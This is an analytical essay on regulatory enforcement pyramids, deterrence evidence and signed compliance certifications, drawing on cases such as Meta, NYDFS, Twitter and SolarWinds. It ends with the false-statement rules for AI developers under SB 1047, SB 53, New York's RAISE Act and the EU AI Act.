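Ian Ayres and John Braithwaite published the best-known theory of escalation in 1992. They arranged a regulator's options in a pyramid, with persuasion at the wide base, warnings and civil penalties above it, and criminal penalties and the loss of a license near the top. The regulator starts with persuasion, moves up if the firm refuses to cooperate, and moves back down if it starts to comply. Ayres and Braithwaite argued that persuasion works better when firms believe the regulator can and will use the penalties at the top.

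They also thought the middle of the pyramid was essential. If a regulator can only send a polite letter or close the plant, firms will expect the letter nearly every time, because no official wants to put hundreds of people out of work over a late report.

### How small fines can be enough

Winston Harrington showed in 1988 that a regulator can get firms to comply even when the expected fine is smaller than the cost of complying. In his model, the regulator moves a firm from a lenient group to a strict group if an inspection finds a violation, and gives the firm a chance to return if a later inspection finds it complying.

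In *An Experimental Study of Compliance and Leverage in Auditing and Regulatory Enforcement*, Cason and Gangadharan (2006) set the cost of complying at $200 a year. The regulator inspects one in five firms in the lenient group and fines violators $50, for an expected fine of $10 a year. In the strict group it inspects half the firms and fines violators $300, for an expected fine of $150. Both expected fines are lower than the cost of complying, so if firms looked only one year ahead, none would comply in either group.

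But a firm that complies while in the strict group has a chance of returning to the lenient group, where it can violate the rules cheaply. The table shows the total expected costs from now on for a firm that starts in the strict group, with each year weighted at 90% of the year before.

| What the firm does | 90% chance of returning after passing an inspection | 10% chance of returning |
|---|---|---|
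| Complies in the strict group, violates in the lenient one | $877 | $1,737 |
| Always violates | $1,500 | $1,500 |
| Always complies | $2,000 | $2,000 |

If the firm has a 90% chance of returning from the strict group, it complies whenever it is in that group, which is about 31% of the time. Its fines average only about $7 a year. If the chance is 10%, it doesn't comply and pays the fines instead. A regulator that never forgives past violators can therefore get less compliance.

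Cason and Gangadharan tested the model on 114 students. In the version with the 90% chance, participants complied 63% of the time in the strict group and 11% in the lenient group, while the model predicted 100% and 0%. They responded to the incentives in the expected direction, but less strongly than the model predicted.

Raymond (1999), in *Enforcement leverage when penalties are restricted*, found that the model's results don't necessarily hold when the regulator doesn't know each firm's compliance costs. Heyes and Rickman, in *Regulatory dealing*, offered another explanation for high compliance despite small fines, in which a regulator tolerates some violations in return for better compliance elsewhere.

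There is some evidence that escalation works on real polluters. The EPA fines repeat offenders more heavily and labels the worst of them high priority violators. In *Escalation of Scrutiny*, Blundell, Gowrisankaran and Langer (2020) estimated a model of how plants subject to air pollution rules decide whether to invest in cleaner equipment. They calculated that if the EPA stopped treating past violators more severely but collected the same total in fines, the damage from pollution would rise by 164%. To prevent that rise without escalation, fines would have to increase by 519%. These figures come from simulations, since the EPA has not tried this, and they concern escalation from small fines to larger ones, so they don't show that a regulator needs the threat of prison.

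### What the deterrence reviews found

*Corporate Crime Deterrence* (Simpson, Rorie and colleagues, 2014), written for the Campbell Collaboration, was the first systematic review of whether legal measures reduce corporate crime. It covered 265 eligible studies and grouped the results by type of measure and by whether they concerned individuals, companies or whole areas. Of its 25 average effects, 16 pointed toward deterrence, but only four were statistically significant.

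The table shows some of these averages for studies that correlated a measure with offending at one point in time. A positive number means the measure was associated with less offending.

| Measure | Individuals | Companies |
|---|---|---|
| Punitive sanctions | 0.03 (11 results) | 0.08 (10 results) |
| Regulatory policy, such as inspections | 0.10 (2 results) | −0.06 (18 results) |
| Several measures together | 0.10 (5 results) | 0.11 (6 results) |

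Even the largest of these, 0.11, would explain only about 1% of the variation in offending between companies. None of the averages for punitive sanctions was significant. The results for regulatory policy also depended on the statistical method. Studies that compared groups of companies found a large and significant deterrent effect, while those that used correlations found none.

Better studies tended to find less deterrence, and punitive sanctions had a weaker effect in studies that adjusted for other influences. Simpson and colleagues suggest that something that accompanies punishment, such as damage to a company's reputation, may cause some of the deterrence.

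A follow-up review, *What Works?* (Schell-Busey, Simpson and colleagues, 2016), analyzed 80 results from 58 studies. Only combinations of measures had a consistent, significant effect on both individuals and companies. Schell-Busey and colleagues think regular inspections with some education or cooperation may also reduce offending substantially, which they see as similar to Braithwaite's approach. *In Search of Donald Campbell* (Braithwaite, 2016) welcomed the review but noted the limits of many of the studies.

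The support for the pyramid is indirect, however. Even if a study shows that inspections and fines together reduce violations, it doesn't show that the regulator should use them in a particular order, or that it needs prosecution at the top. The reviews' categories also don't separate criminal from civil punishment, so they can't show how much the threat of prison adds to deterrence.

### Comparing prosecuted and fined firms

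Researchers can't simply compare prosecuted firms with firms that paid civil fines, because prosecutors choose the worst cases. Suppose that, without any punishment, 40% of the firms that prosecutors choose would break the rules again, compared with 10% of the rest. If prosecution halves the first rate and civil fines don't change the second, 20% of prosecuted firms will reoffend, compared with 10% of fined firms. Prosecution would then look less effective than fines, even though only prosecution reduced reoffending.

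Uhlmann's data show how selective prosecutors are. He and 120 law students reviewed court documents from EPA-investigated pollution cases that led to federal charges from 2005 to 2010. They looked for four aggravating factors: serious harm, deception, repeated violations, and operating outside the regulatory system, such as without a permit. At least one factor was present for 96% of the defendants, and two or more for 74%. Deception was present for 63%, and 39% had been deceptive in required reports or records.

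Only one of the 864 defendants faced charges for recordkeeping failures alone, which suggests that a firm that merely files a form late is unlikely to be prosecuted. The figures don't show how likely a lie is to lead to prosecution. The Justice Department doesn't publish the cases it declines, and civil settlements rarely record whether anyone lied, so Uhlmann had no comparison group. The data also come from prosecutors' own charging documents.

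A comparison of punished firms would also miss any effect on other firms. Shimshack and Ward (2005) studied how a sanction against one plant affects others under the same regulator, and concluded that the regulator's reputation was the main source of deterrence. If other firms also behave better when they see a prosecution, the comparison will understate how useful prosecution is.

A better study would look for places or periods where prosecution became more likely for reasons unrelated to firms' behavior, such as the opening of a new investigators' office, while civil enforcement stayed the same. Ozymy (2023), in *Prosecuting Individuals Under the Clean Water Act*, still described the deterrent effect of criminal prosecution for water pollution as an open empirical question.

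### A threat that prosecutors seldom carry out

American courts sentence few companies. The U.S. Sentencing Commission's *Sentenced Organizations* counts 110 in fiscal year 2025, 37% of them for environmental crimes and 23% for fraud. False statements made up a fifth of the fraud cases, or about five organizations. The previous year, the Commission counted 80 organizations, about nine of them for false statements. Some of the environmental cases involved false reports too, so the true numbers are probably higher, but they are still far smaller than the number of certifications that firms sign.

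The number of organizations sentenced fell from 132 in 2016 to 90 in 2021, rose to 113 in 2023, fell to 80 in 2024 and rose again to 110 in 2025. Courts often sentence a company long after the investigation began, so the rise in 2025 is weak evidence of how prosecutors behaved that year. Other counts suggest that prosecutors became less active. Gibson Dunn's *Corporate Resolutions 2025 Year-End Update* (2026) found 74 corporate guilty pleas, settlements and public decisions not to prosecute in 2025, down from 104 in 2024. Paul, Weiss' *Department of Justice Corporate Enforcement 2025 Year in Review* counted only 34, of which 21 were guilty pleas, but it also reported a slowdown. In July 2026 Common Dreams (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that 12 companies had pleaded guilty so far that year.

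Small firms face most of the prosecutions. About two-thirds of the organizations sentenced in 2025 had fewer than 50 employees, and about a fifth had 1,000 or more. Most American companies are small, so this doesn't prove that prosecutors favor large ones. But Public Citizen's *During Biden's Final Year, Prosecutions of Corporate Criminals Fell* reports that companies that receive leniency agreements, in which prosecutors hold back or drop charges on certain conditions, tend to be bigger. The advocacy group found that 15% of such agreements with large corporations involved repeat offenders, who should face harsher penalties under an enforcement pyramid.

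A low number of prosecutions could mean that the threat deters misreporting so well that prosecutors rarely need to carry it out. It could also mean that prosecutors rarely charge violators and that firms have noticed. Prosecutors can't keep a threat credible forever without using it. The Harrington model doesn't show otherwise, because its regulator inspects half the firms in the strict group and fines the violators.

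### Facebook's chief executive signs

Facebook's dealings with the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces US consumer protection law, show how far a case can escalate without criminal prosecution. In 2012 the company accepted an order that barred it from misrepresenting its privacy practices. In 2019 the FTC accused it of breaking that order, and Facebook agreed to pay a $5 billion civil penalty and accept a stricter order.

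The new order required the chief executive, Mark Zuckerberg, and the company's compliance officers to certify separately, every quarter, that Facebook was complying with the order's privacy program. They also had to certify every year that it was complying with the whole order. According to the FTC (2019), a false certification would expose them to personal civil and criminal penalties. Zuckerberg could not delegate this to a subordinate, and only a committee of the board could remove the compliance officers. An outside assessor also had to examine the privacy program.

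In May 2023 the FTC alleged that Facebook, by then renamed Meta, had not fully complied. It said the assessor had found several gaps and weaknesses in the privacy program. It also alleged that the company had misled parents about whom their children could talk to on Messenger Kids, and had given some app developers access to users' private data after promising to cut it off. Meta disputed the allegations and went to court to stop the proceedings.

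Some of the alleged conduct took place before the 2019 order came into force in 2020, so that conduct can't show that a later certification was false. The gaps in the privacy program are more relevant, but a program can have weaknesses and still comply "in all material respects". Even if it doesn't, the chief executive may sincerely believe that it does. As with Massey Energy's statement that it strove to comply, a prosecutor would have to prove what the signer believed about a very general claim.

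In 2023, the FTC responded to doubts about Meta's privacy program by proposing a tougher order against the company, which would bar it from launching new products until the outside assessor confirmed in writing that the program fully complied. The agency did not accuse Zuckerberg of signing a false certification. The personal threat to Zuckerberg may still have made Meta more careful, but there is no similar company without the certification to compare it with.

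### New York's annual cybersecurity certification

Since 2018, the New York State Department of Financial Services (NYDFS) has required the banks, insurers and other financial firms it supervises to certify every year that they complied with its cybersecurity rules. Since an amendment in November 2023, a firm must file a statement by April 15 that it either materially complied in the previous year or did not. A firm that admits non-compliance must also list the rules it broke and say when it will fix the problems. The highest-ranking executive and the head of information security both sign the statement.

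Paul Hastings' *You've Got Mail* explains that the firm must also base its certification on data and documents sufficient to demonstrate compliance, which it keeps for five years. The firm doesn't submit these records, so the department sees them only if it investigates.

Lying in a certification could be a crime under New York's general law against filing false documents with a public office. But the department's cases are civil, and it calls the certifications "improper", which it can do without proving that the signer lied.

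One early case concerned the lender Residential Mortgage. An employee approved a login request she hadn't made, which let an intruder into her email. The company blocked the intruder and did nothing more. According to Crowell & Moring's *Recent Cyber Incidents Likely to Expose Lacking Substance in Risk Assessments*, it then certified in 2020 that it had complied with the rules throughout 2019, although it had not reported the breach within the required 72 hours. The New York Department of Financial Services found out through a routine examination, according to Jones Day's *New York Department of Financial Services Imposes Penalty and Consent Order* (2021).

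Healthplex, which manages dental insurance, certified on time for four years. After a breach, it waited more than four months to tell the department. Investigators then found that it had not required a second proof of identity for logging in to its network from outside. The department therefore treated all four certifications, for 2018 to 2021, as improper. In August 2025 the company agreed to pay $2 million and to hire an outside auditor. An auditor could have found the missing login control in the first year, without a breach.

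The department has kept bringing cases, though not all of them turned on a certification:

- Several auto insurers paid a total of $19 million for violations that included improper filings, according to Mondaq's *Cyber Enforcement Hits Hard*.
- Delta Dental paid $2.25 million in April 2026 over late notice of a breach and inadequate policies on disposing of data, as Crowell & Moring report.
- Order Express, a small money transmitter, agreed in August 2026 to pay $250,000 because its risk assessment was inadequate, according to Data Protection Report's *NYDFS levies $250,000 fine on licensee for inadequate cyber risk assessment* (2026).

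New York enforces its certification more actively than the SEC enforces the certification of company accounts, partly because New York doesn't have to prove knowledge. But a firm that is never breached or examined can certify falsely for years, and these cases don't show how many do. The Residential Mortgage and Healthplex certifications also predate the 2023 amendment, so they can't show whether firms are more honest now that they can admit noncompliance. The department could find out by examining a random sample of the firms that certify compliance and publishing the results, along with the number of firms that admit noncompliance.

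### Do criminal threats make firms defensive?

A firm that fears prosecution may stop talking to its regulator. Its lawyers may check every answer and its engineers may avoid putting doubts in writing, so a problem that an inspector could have helped to fix stays hidden. *Certainty of Punishment*, a study of environmental enforcement, cites earlier research in which explicit threats and coercive inspection styles reduced compliance. This fits Bruno Frey's argument about threats and voluntary compliance. Threats seem to reduce compliance most when the penalty is small.

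This is a serious objection to threatening every firm with prison at first contact. It is weaker against an enforcement pyramid, because a regulator that begins with advice makes no explicit threat to a cooperative firm. If the crime is lying, an honest firm can also still admit mistakes, as long as admitting them is reasonably safe. The Justice Department tries to make this safer by offering to drop cases against companies that report their own misconduct, if there are no aggravating circumstances. New York's second form lets firms report a failure truthfully but doesn't promise leniency.

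The numbers in Harrington's model support this reply. The firm in the strict group complied when it had a good chance of returning to the lenient group, but not when it had almost no chance. A firm also needs to expect milder treatment before it will confess, as in Kaplow and Shavell's model.

However, even with an admission form, a firm that certifies its compliance every year may expose earlier false certifications by admitting a failure. Suppose a New York bank wrongly certified its compliance for three years, and a new head of security discovers the mistake in the fourth. Admitting it would suggest that the bank had been non-compliant all along, and would give investigators a reason to look at the three earlier filings and the people who signed them. The longer a firm has been certifying, the more it risks by telling the truth. To help the earlier signers, a safe harbor would have to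 let them correct the old certifications too, perhaps within a fixed period after somebody at the firm discovers the error, with no protection for anyone who had known at the time.

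## Where the cost and risk go when someone must sign

A firm can respond to a signature requirement without becoming more honest. It can have junior staff sign first, insure the signer, weaken the wording of its statements, or leave the market that the law covers. These responses are displacement if they move the misconduct, cost or risk elsewhere without reducing it. But a response can shift risk onto other people and still reduce misreporting, so showing that someone else now fears prison is not enough to establish displacement.

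### How to tell displacement from deterrence

Researchers have to measure the harm itself, including any harm outside the group that must sign. Suppose a law makes factories swear to how much waste they put into a river. Before the law, they reported 1,000 tons a year, and independent sensors measured the same amount. A year later, they report 700 tons, but the sensors show 800. Discharges by contractors the law doesn't cover have risen from 200 tons to 350.

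Suppose a law requires firms to swear to their waste reports, and the reported total then falls by 300 tons. Of those, 100 tons still go into the river unreported, 150 have moved to contractors, and only 50 have been eliminated. Researchers could not learn this by counting signed forms or prosecutions, and the number of prosecutions also depends on how hard inspectors look. They would also need to compare the river with a similar one that the law doesn't cover, because a recession could have reduced the waste.

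Studies of E-Verify came close to this test when they found that some lost jobs had moved to firms that didn't check. Research on company accounts attempted it by looking for manipulation of real business activity as well as of accruals. To test for most other responses, researchers would need data that firms rarely publish.

| Response | Who bears the cost or risk | Data that would reveal it |
|---|---|---|
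| Subordinates sign first | Junior managers and engineers | Refusals and exceptions on internal forms, and errors that auditors find later |
| More lawyers and compliance staff | Shareholders and customers | Compliance spending set against errors that outsiders find |
| Insurance and indemnity | Shareholders and insurers | Policy terms, premiums, and who paid past settlements |
| Higher pay or resignations | Shareholders, or the next signer | Pay and turnover of signers and of similar officers who don't sign |
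| Narrower or vaguer statements | Regulators, investors and customers | The number of checkable claims in each year's statement |
| Deliberate ignorance | People harmed by hidden problems | How many problems found by outsiders appear in the firm's own records |
| Leaving the regulated market | Outside shareholders | Exits before and after the rule, and the firm's conduct afterwards |

### Certification by subordinates

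A chief executive can't personally check every sale in the accounts, so many companies ask managers to sign internal statements, called sub-certifications, about their own departments before the top officers certify the company's accounts. The Sarbanes-Oxley Act doesn't require sub-certifications. In July 2002, soon after the SEC ordered officers of large companies to swear to their accounts, the Los Angeles Times (2002) reported that chief executives were already making subordinates sign similar statements under oath.

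Some of this shift in risk is intended. A divisional manager knows far more than the chief executive about whether the division recorded a sale too early. A manager who has to sign may look for such errors and report them while the company can still correct the accounts. Deloitte, which advises companies on these sign-off programs, recommends them as a way to promote accountability and timely reporting.

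Even when every manager signs a form confirming the figures, there can be a large chance that at least one form is wrong. With ten managers who each have a 95% chance of being right, independently of the others, that chance is 40%. The forms can also protect the chief executive, who can cite them to claim more easily to have believed the accounts. But if one manager writes that the figures are wrong, the chief executive can no longer claim not to have known.

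Having junior managers sign before executives do helps most when the junior managers can safely refuse. Stephen Poss, a lawyer quoted by Compliance Week, described executives who think sub-certifications are all they need before signing their own. FindLaw's *Please Sign Here* warns that when enough people sign, nobody may know who is ultimately responsible.

Sub-certification may also discourage employees from reporting fraud. In one experiment, participants felt less personally responsible for reporting a superior's fraud, and were less inclined to do so, when the superior had signed a sub-certification denying any fraud. The experiment measured stated intentions, and real employees might behave differently.

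The experiment also didn't test the main argument for sub-certification chains, which is that people search harder for problems when they must sign. A company could test this by introducing them in randomly chosen divisions first. If the chains work, managers in those divisions should disclose more errors before the accounts go out, and auditors should find fewer afterwards. Without such evidence, the case for chains rests mostly on professional advice and plausible reasoning.

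### Twitter loses its compliance officers

In May 2022 Twitter agreed to pay $150 million over targeting advertisements with phone numbers and email addresses that people had supplied for account security. The FTC's *Stipulated Order for Civil Penalty, Monetary Judgment, and Injunctive Relief* (2022) also required a privacy and security program, which a senior manager or officer had to certify every year. The signer could reasonably rely on the knowledge of expert colleagues, so the order allowed a chain of reliance. But outside assessors also had to examine the program, and they could not rely mainly on management's attestations.

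Elon Musk took control of the company on October 27, 2022. The order required a notice, sworn under penalty of perjury, within 14 days of certain changes in the company's structure, which would have been November 10 if the takeover counted. According to X Corp.'s *Petition to Reopen and Set Aside* (2026), the heads of information security and compliance resigned on November 9 and the chief privacy officer on November 10. (X Corp. is Twitter's successor.)

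Twitter had just laid off half its staff. The cuts included a six-person team that monitored how outside partners used Twitter's data, Gallagher and Wagner (2022) reported in *Twitter lawyer to employees fearing a FTC crackdown over privacy violations*. A member of the legal team then warned colleagues in a note that the company would ask engineers to certify their own compliance with the FTC's requirements, and predicted that this would create a huge amount of "personal, professional and legal risk" for the engineers.

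Musk's lawyer, Alex Spiro, told employees that the company was liable and that they would not go to jail. He was right that an engineer doesn't commit a crime just because an employer breaks a civil order. But an engineer who knowingly signed a false statement for the FTC could still be prosecuted, because § 1001 applies to individuals too. Employees also had reason to worry because a jury had convicted Uber's former security chief, Joe Sullivan, a month earlier in a case about concealing a hack.

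The three officers may have left because they didn't want to answer for the new owner's decisions. The timing fits, but they had plenty of other reasons to leave a company in that state. The warning about engineers described a plan and doesn't establish that any of them signed. If they had, they would have been vouching for their own code just as the company got rid of people who could have checked it.

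In a February 2024 letter to Congress, the FTC's chair, Lina Khan, wrote that the officers' departures had left nobody responsible for adapting Twitter's data policies to the order. Some employees still protected users' data. In December 2022 Musk reportedly told staff to give an outsider full access to the company's systems. Longtime security employees feared that this would expose private information and violate the order, so they had colleagues operate the systems for outsiders instead. The order seems to have changed what these employees did, even though they were not signing anything.

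X argues that it has never violated the order and that compliance has cost it close to $17 million. It reports that FTI Consulting, an assessor the FTC approved after EY withdrew in early 2023, found no material noncompliance between May 2023 and May 2025. X was petitioning the FTC to cancel the order, so it had a strong incentive to quote the most favorable findings. The period also starts six months after the resignations, so the finding is little evidence of compliance during the riskiest months. The petition was still pending in late July 2026, when three senators urged the FTC to reject it (Mathur-Ashton, 2026, *Senators Urge FTC To Deny X's Petition To Drop Settlement*).

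### SolarWinds and its security chief

In October 2023 the SEC sued SolarWinds and its head of security, Timothy Brown, for fraud. Hackers had used a tampered SolarWinds software update to get into federal agencies in 2020. The SEC charged no other individual. Bloomberg Government's *SEC to Drop Controversial SolarWinds Cyberattack Lawsuit* describes the case as the SEC's first against a computer security executive over a cybersecurity issue.

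The most important document was an unsworn "Security Statement" on the company's website. According to Jenner & Block's *The SEC Charges SolarWinds and Its CISO with Fraud*, the statement claimed that SolarWinds followed a recognized security framework, developed its software securely, and had strong passwords and access controls. The SEC alleged that these claims were misleading and that Brown was responsible for creating and approving them.

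Brown had also signed sub-certifications every quarter. According to WilmerHale's *SEC Charges SolarWinds and CISO with Fraud and Internal Controls Failures* (2023), the SEC accused him of knowing they were false, or of being reckless or negligent in not knowing. In one example from the complaint, an engineer warned in June 2018 that people could log on to SolarWinds' private network from devices the company didn't manage, and Brown did not take the warning further. Brown's lawyer replied that Brown had done his job with diligence and integrity.

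In July 2024 Judge Paul Engelmayer dismissed most of the SEC's case against SolarWinds, including the claims about the company's securities filings. Only claims about the Security Statement survived (Harvard Law School Forum on Corporate Governance, *Court Dismisses Most of SEC's Claims Against SolarWinds*, 2024). SolarWinds had addressed that statement to customers, but investors could also read it.

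The judge's reasoning about Brown should worry anyone who approves such a statement. Parker Poe (2024) quotes his view that, given Brown's position and duties, "the only rational inference" was that Brown knew of the problems. The judge was deciding whether the case could go ahead, so he had to assume the SEC's allegations were true. Still, he accepted a person's job and internal messages in place of direct proof of knowledge, at least at that stage.

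No court decided whether the statement was false or what Brown knew. The two sides announced a settlement in principle in July 2025, but in November the SEC permanently dropped the case. The SEC's *Joint Stipulation to Dismiss, and Releases* (2025) describes the dismissal as discretionary and not necessarily a reflection of the agency's position on other cases. SolarWinds and Brown gave up any claim to recover their legal fees from the government. Brown paid no penalty, but he had spent two years as the only individual accused over a statement that helped his employer sell software.

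Industry leaders also feared that the case would discourage security chiefs from documenting weaknesses, according to American Banker's *SolarWinds and CISO cleared as SEC dismisses lawsuit*. That would amount to deliberate ignorance, because executives can't read warnings that nobody writes. But this was only a fear, and the case could also have the opposite effect, since a security chief who reads an alarming message from an engineer can reduce the legal risk by passing it on and correcting the public statement. To see which response is more common, researchers could check how often a company's own records had already mentioned the flaws that outside testers found.

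### Saying less

A company can also protect its signers by making its claims harder to disprove. Suppose its website states that every remote connection requires a second proof of identity. After a case like SolarWinds, its lawyers might replace this with a promise of "measures designed to protect remote access". If the company's security stays the same, customers know less about it, so the new wording is an improvement only if the original claim was false.

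Legislators can limit this by prescribing the words, as they did for company accounts, but signers may still depart from the form. The SEC (2002) found that officers of 16 companies, about 2% of those with an August 14 deadline, had filed explanations or other wording instead of certifying that their reports were accurate and complete. Some may have been evasive, but others were probably following the SEC's order, which invited officers who couldn't swear to explain why.

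### Lawyers, insurance and higher pay

In 2002, the Los Angeles Times reported on executives who were rechecking their accounting procedures and buying more liability insurance. Both cost money, but only rechecking can find an error in the accounts. A lawyer hired to review a statement may discover that a claim is false or just make it vaguer.

Insurance for directors and officers can pay for a legal defense and often for a civil settlement. It can't take over a prison sentence, and policies typically exclude deliberate fraud once a final court ruling establishes it. Indemnity, the company's own promise to cover an officer's costs, has similar limits. Under Delaware law, which governs many large American companies, a company can indemnify an officer who loses a criminal case only if the officer acted in good faith and had no reasonable cause to think the conduct unlawful. A signer convicted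 of knowingly lying would rarely qualify, but one who settles without admitting fraud may still be covered, at least for legal costs.

This makes a criminal penalty harder to pass on than a civil one. Suppose legal costs make up $3 million of the $30 million that the signer in the earlier example would lose from a conviction. If an insurer pays them, the expected loss falls only from $0.6 million to $0.54 million, still above the $0.5 million bonus, so the signer refuses. A $6 million civil penalty that required no proof of knowledge would deter the same signer equally well if the signer had to pay it, but if the insurer may lawfully pay all of it, the signer risks only a damaged reputation.

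Extra pay for the signer is harmless if it compensates an honest officer for the risk of a wrongful accusation, but it can also persuade a dishonest officer to sign. A rise in signers' pay would therefore show that shareholders were bearing some of the risk, but not whether the statements had become more accurate.

### Leaving the stock market's rules

Some companies can avoid certification by "going dark", meaning they stop reporting to the SEC while investors continue to trade their shares. A company generally qualifies if it has fewer than 300 shareholders of record. A broker holding shares for thousands of customers counts as one shareholder, so a company with many investors can qualify.

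Leuz, Triantis and Wang (2008), in *Why Do Firms Go Dark?*, studied about 480 companies that went dark between 1998 and 2004, meaning they stopped reporting to the SEC while their shares kept trading. Around 300 of them did so in 2003 and 2004. After adjusting for market conditions and longer-term trends, Leuz and colleagues estimated that about ten more companies a month went dark after the Sarbanes-Oxley Act than before. They found no similar rise in companies going private, where outside investors are bought out and trading stops.

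Outside shareholders bore much of the cost. Compared with companies of similar size, share prices fell by about 7.5% within two days of the news and about 10% over two weeks. Managers usually said they were saving money, and many probably were. Companies in financial trouble were more likely to leave, and the shares may have fallen because investors took the decision as a sign of more trouble ahead.

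Cost doesn't fully explain why companies went dark. Those with weak boards, or with more cash than they could profitably invest, were also more likely to do so. So were companies with unusually large accruals, a possible sign of manipulation, although this effect was small. A company at the upper quartile on that measure was 14% more likely to go dark than one at the lower quartile, with a chance of about 3.2% rather than 2.8%. Afterwards, few companies posted even information that would have cost little to provide on their websites. Leuz and colleagues conclude that some insiders wanted to escape scrutiny, particularly after the Act increased it.

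A separate study with the same title, *Why Do Firms Go Dark?* by Marosi and Massoud (2007), also found that compliance costs led companies to deregister, and that companies whose insiders owned more of the shares were more likely to do so. *Why Do Foreign Firms Leave U.S. Equity Markets?*, by Craig Doidge, Andrew Karolyi and René Stulz, found that departures of foreign companies jumped when the SEC made leaving easier in 2007, and that the companies that left had been growing slowly and needed less capital.

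Having to sign was probably not the main reason companies went dark. More companies left after the SEC proposed detailed rules for the Act's yearly assessment of internal controls, which companies considered its most expensive requirement, and fewer left after the SEC postponed those rules in February 2004. Chief executives had to certify the accounts throughout, so if they had mainly wanted to avoid signing, the postponement should have made little difference.

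## What AI developers must now state about safety, and what happens if it is false

In 2024, California legislators considered SB 1047, a bill by state senator Scott Wiener to make AI companies certify their safety work much as chief executives certify company accounts. It covered companies that used more than 10^26 arithmetic operations, at a cost of over $100 million, to train a model. A senior officer would have had to certify every year, under penalty of perjury, that the company had followed the bill's safety rules. Legislators removed the perjury clause before they passed the bill, and the governor then vetoed it. California and New York have since adopted civil rather than criminal penalties for AI developers that give false safety information, as the European Union had already done earlier in 2024.

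### What the officer would have certified

The April version of the California Legislature's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier Artificial Intelligence Models Act* (2024) exempted a developer from many of the bill's duties if it could "reasonably exclude the possibility" that its model had a hazardous capability, such as helping someone make a weapon that could cause mass casualties. The developer had to certify the basis for this conclusion under penalty of perjury. A developer that claimed the exemption wrongly but in good faith was still in compliance if it reported the error within 30 days of finishing training and stopped operating the model until it had met the other requirements.

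By July the exemption had gone. The California Legislature's new text required an annual certification from the chief technology officer or someone more senior, and another certification within 30 days of a model's first release. A new state agency, the Frontier Model Division, would receive them. Besides compliance with the bill, the annual certification had to cover:

- the serious harms that the model could reasonably cause or enable, and the result of the developer's own assessment of them
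- the risk that the developer's safety protocol would not prevent those harms, even if staff followed it
- how the signer had checked compliance, including the materials they had reviewed, the tests behind the certification, and contact details for any outsiders they had relied on

The third item would have made it harder for signers to remain deliberately ignorant. An officer who had read only a one-page summary would have had to say so in writing or falsely claim to have read the test results. Investigators could have disproved that claim by showing that nobody had sent the officer the results.

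Much of the rest would have been hard to disprove. A prosecutor could have established whether a company was able to shut its model down. But the company's security had to be "appropriate in light of the risks", and its protocol had to give "reasonable assurance" against unreasonable risk. Experts could disagree about both, so an officer who certified too generously would usually have been giving an opinion rather than misstating a fact.

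### Could a wrong prediction have led to prison?

Y Combinator, which funds and advises startups, organized a letter against the bill warning that developers "could go to jail simply for failing to anticipate misuse of their software", as quoted in Transformer's *Tech companies are trying to kill California's AI regulation bill*. The venture capital firm a16z wrote that developers could go to jail for perjury if they misrepresented a model's capabilities to the new agency.

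In *Response to inaccurate, inflammatory statements by Y Combinator & a16z*, Wiener (2024) replied that perjury requires an intentional lie, so good-faith mistakes and incorrect predictions about a model are not perjury. He was right about the law, and Y Combinator's claim was wrong. a16z's statement was more accurate, because an officer who knowingly misrepresented a model's capabilities could have gone to prison.

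An honest officer might still have worried about an investigation. Brookings' *Misrepresentations of California's AI safety bill* (2024) defends Wiener's reading but notes a warning that an ambitious prosecutor could misuse the perjury clause. If an officer certified that a model's safeguards were adequate although two engineers had written that they weren't, the officer would have to explain those messages to investigators, even if the disagreement was sincere. Facing a similarly vague standard and a criminal warning, some listed companies returned pandemic loans they may have been entitled to keep.

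### What the August amendments removed

Wiener amended the bill in August 2024. Calvin, a lawyer at the Center for AI Safety Action Fund, explains in *SB 1047 August 15 Author Amendments Overview* that the certifications became "statements of compliance", which developers would send to the state attorney general. Calvin said that the bill now created no new criminal liability and that the statements would conform with existing law on giving false documents to a public agency. The California Legislature's final text still required the same senior officer to sign and describe how they had checked compliance.

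Brookings thought the change might not matter much, since prosecutors rarely win perjury convictions. But another August amendment also made lying less risky by limiting civil penalties to violations that caused harm or an imminent threat to public safety. If the attorney general discovered a false statement before it had led to either, he could ask a court to order the company to correct it, but he couldn't obtain a civil penalty under the bill.

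Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed the bill on September 29, 2024. In *SB 1047 Veto Message*, Newsom (2024) objected that it covered only the largest and most expensive models, although smaller ones might be just as dangerous, and that it ignored whether a model was used in a high-risk setting. He didn't mention perjury or the signed statements, so we can infer little from the veto about what he thought of them.

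### The laws that did pass

California passed a narrower law, SB 53, in 2025, which took effect in January 2026. *Frontier AI safety regulations* (Kodama and Chen, 2026), a guide from the AI evaluation organization METR, explains that the law covers frontier developers, meaning companies that have used at least 10^26 operations to train a model or have begun a training run of that size. "Large" frontier developers, with revenue above $500 million in the previous year, have more duties.

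*California § 22757.12* (2025) requires every frontier developer to publish a report when it releases a new model. A large developer must also publish and follow a framework for managing catastrophic risks, and summarize its risk assessments and their results in each model's report. About every three months, it must send the state's Office of Emergency Services a summary of any assessment of the risks from using its models internally.

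New York's Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act takes effect on January 1, 2027. It is similar to California's SB 53 but gives developers 72 hours, rather than 15 days, to report a critical safety incident. Both laws allow only 24 hours if someone is at imminent risk of death or serious injury. RAISE also explicitly prohibits materially false or misleading statements in the reports that developers give the state (Pao, Brien and Quinn, *New State AI Laws Create Dual Misrepresentation Risk*, 2026).

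The European Union's AI Act requires developers of the most capable models to assess and reduce serious risks. Most large developers have signed a code of practice that describes how to comply. The code gives them two to 15 days, depending on the harm, to report a serious incident to the European AI Office. Article 101 of the act lets the European Commission fine developers that give it false information.

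| Law | Who receives the information | When a false statement is punishable | Maximum civil penalty |
|---|---|---|---|
| SB 53 | The public and the Office of Emergency Services | It is materially false or misleading, unless the developer made it in good faith and it was reasonable | $1 million per violation |
| RAISE Act, from 2027 | The public and state officials | It is materially false or misleading | $1 million for a first violation, $3 million for later ones |
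| EU AI Act | The European Commission | The developer intentionally or negligently supplied incorrect, incomplete or misleading information | 3% of worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher |

SB 53 doesn't require an officer to swear to any of these statements or sign them. The EU act doesn't require an oath either, and Pao and colleagues don't mention a sworn statement in their account of RAISE.

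### A broad ban with a small fine

SB 53 prohibits AI developers from making materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk from their models or about how they manage that risk. It also prohibits large developers from misstating whether they are following their own frameworks. Both rules cover public statements and reports to the state.

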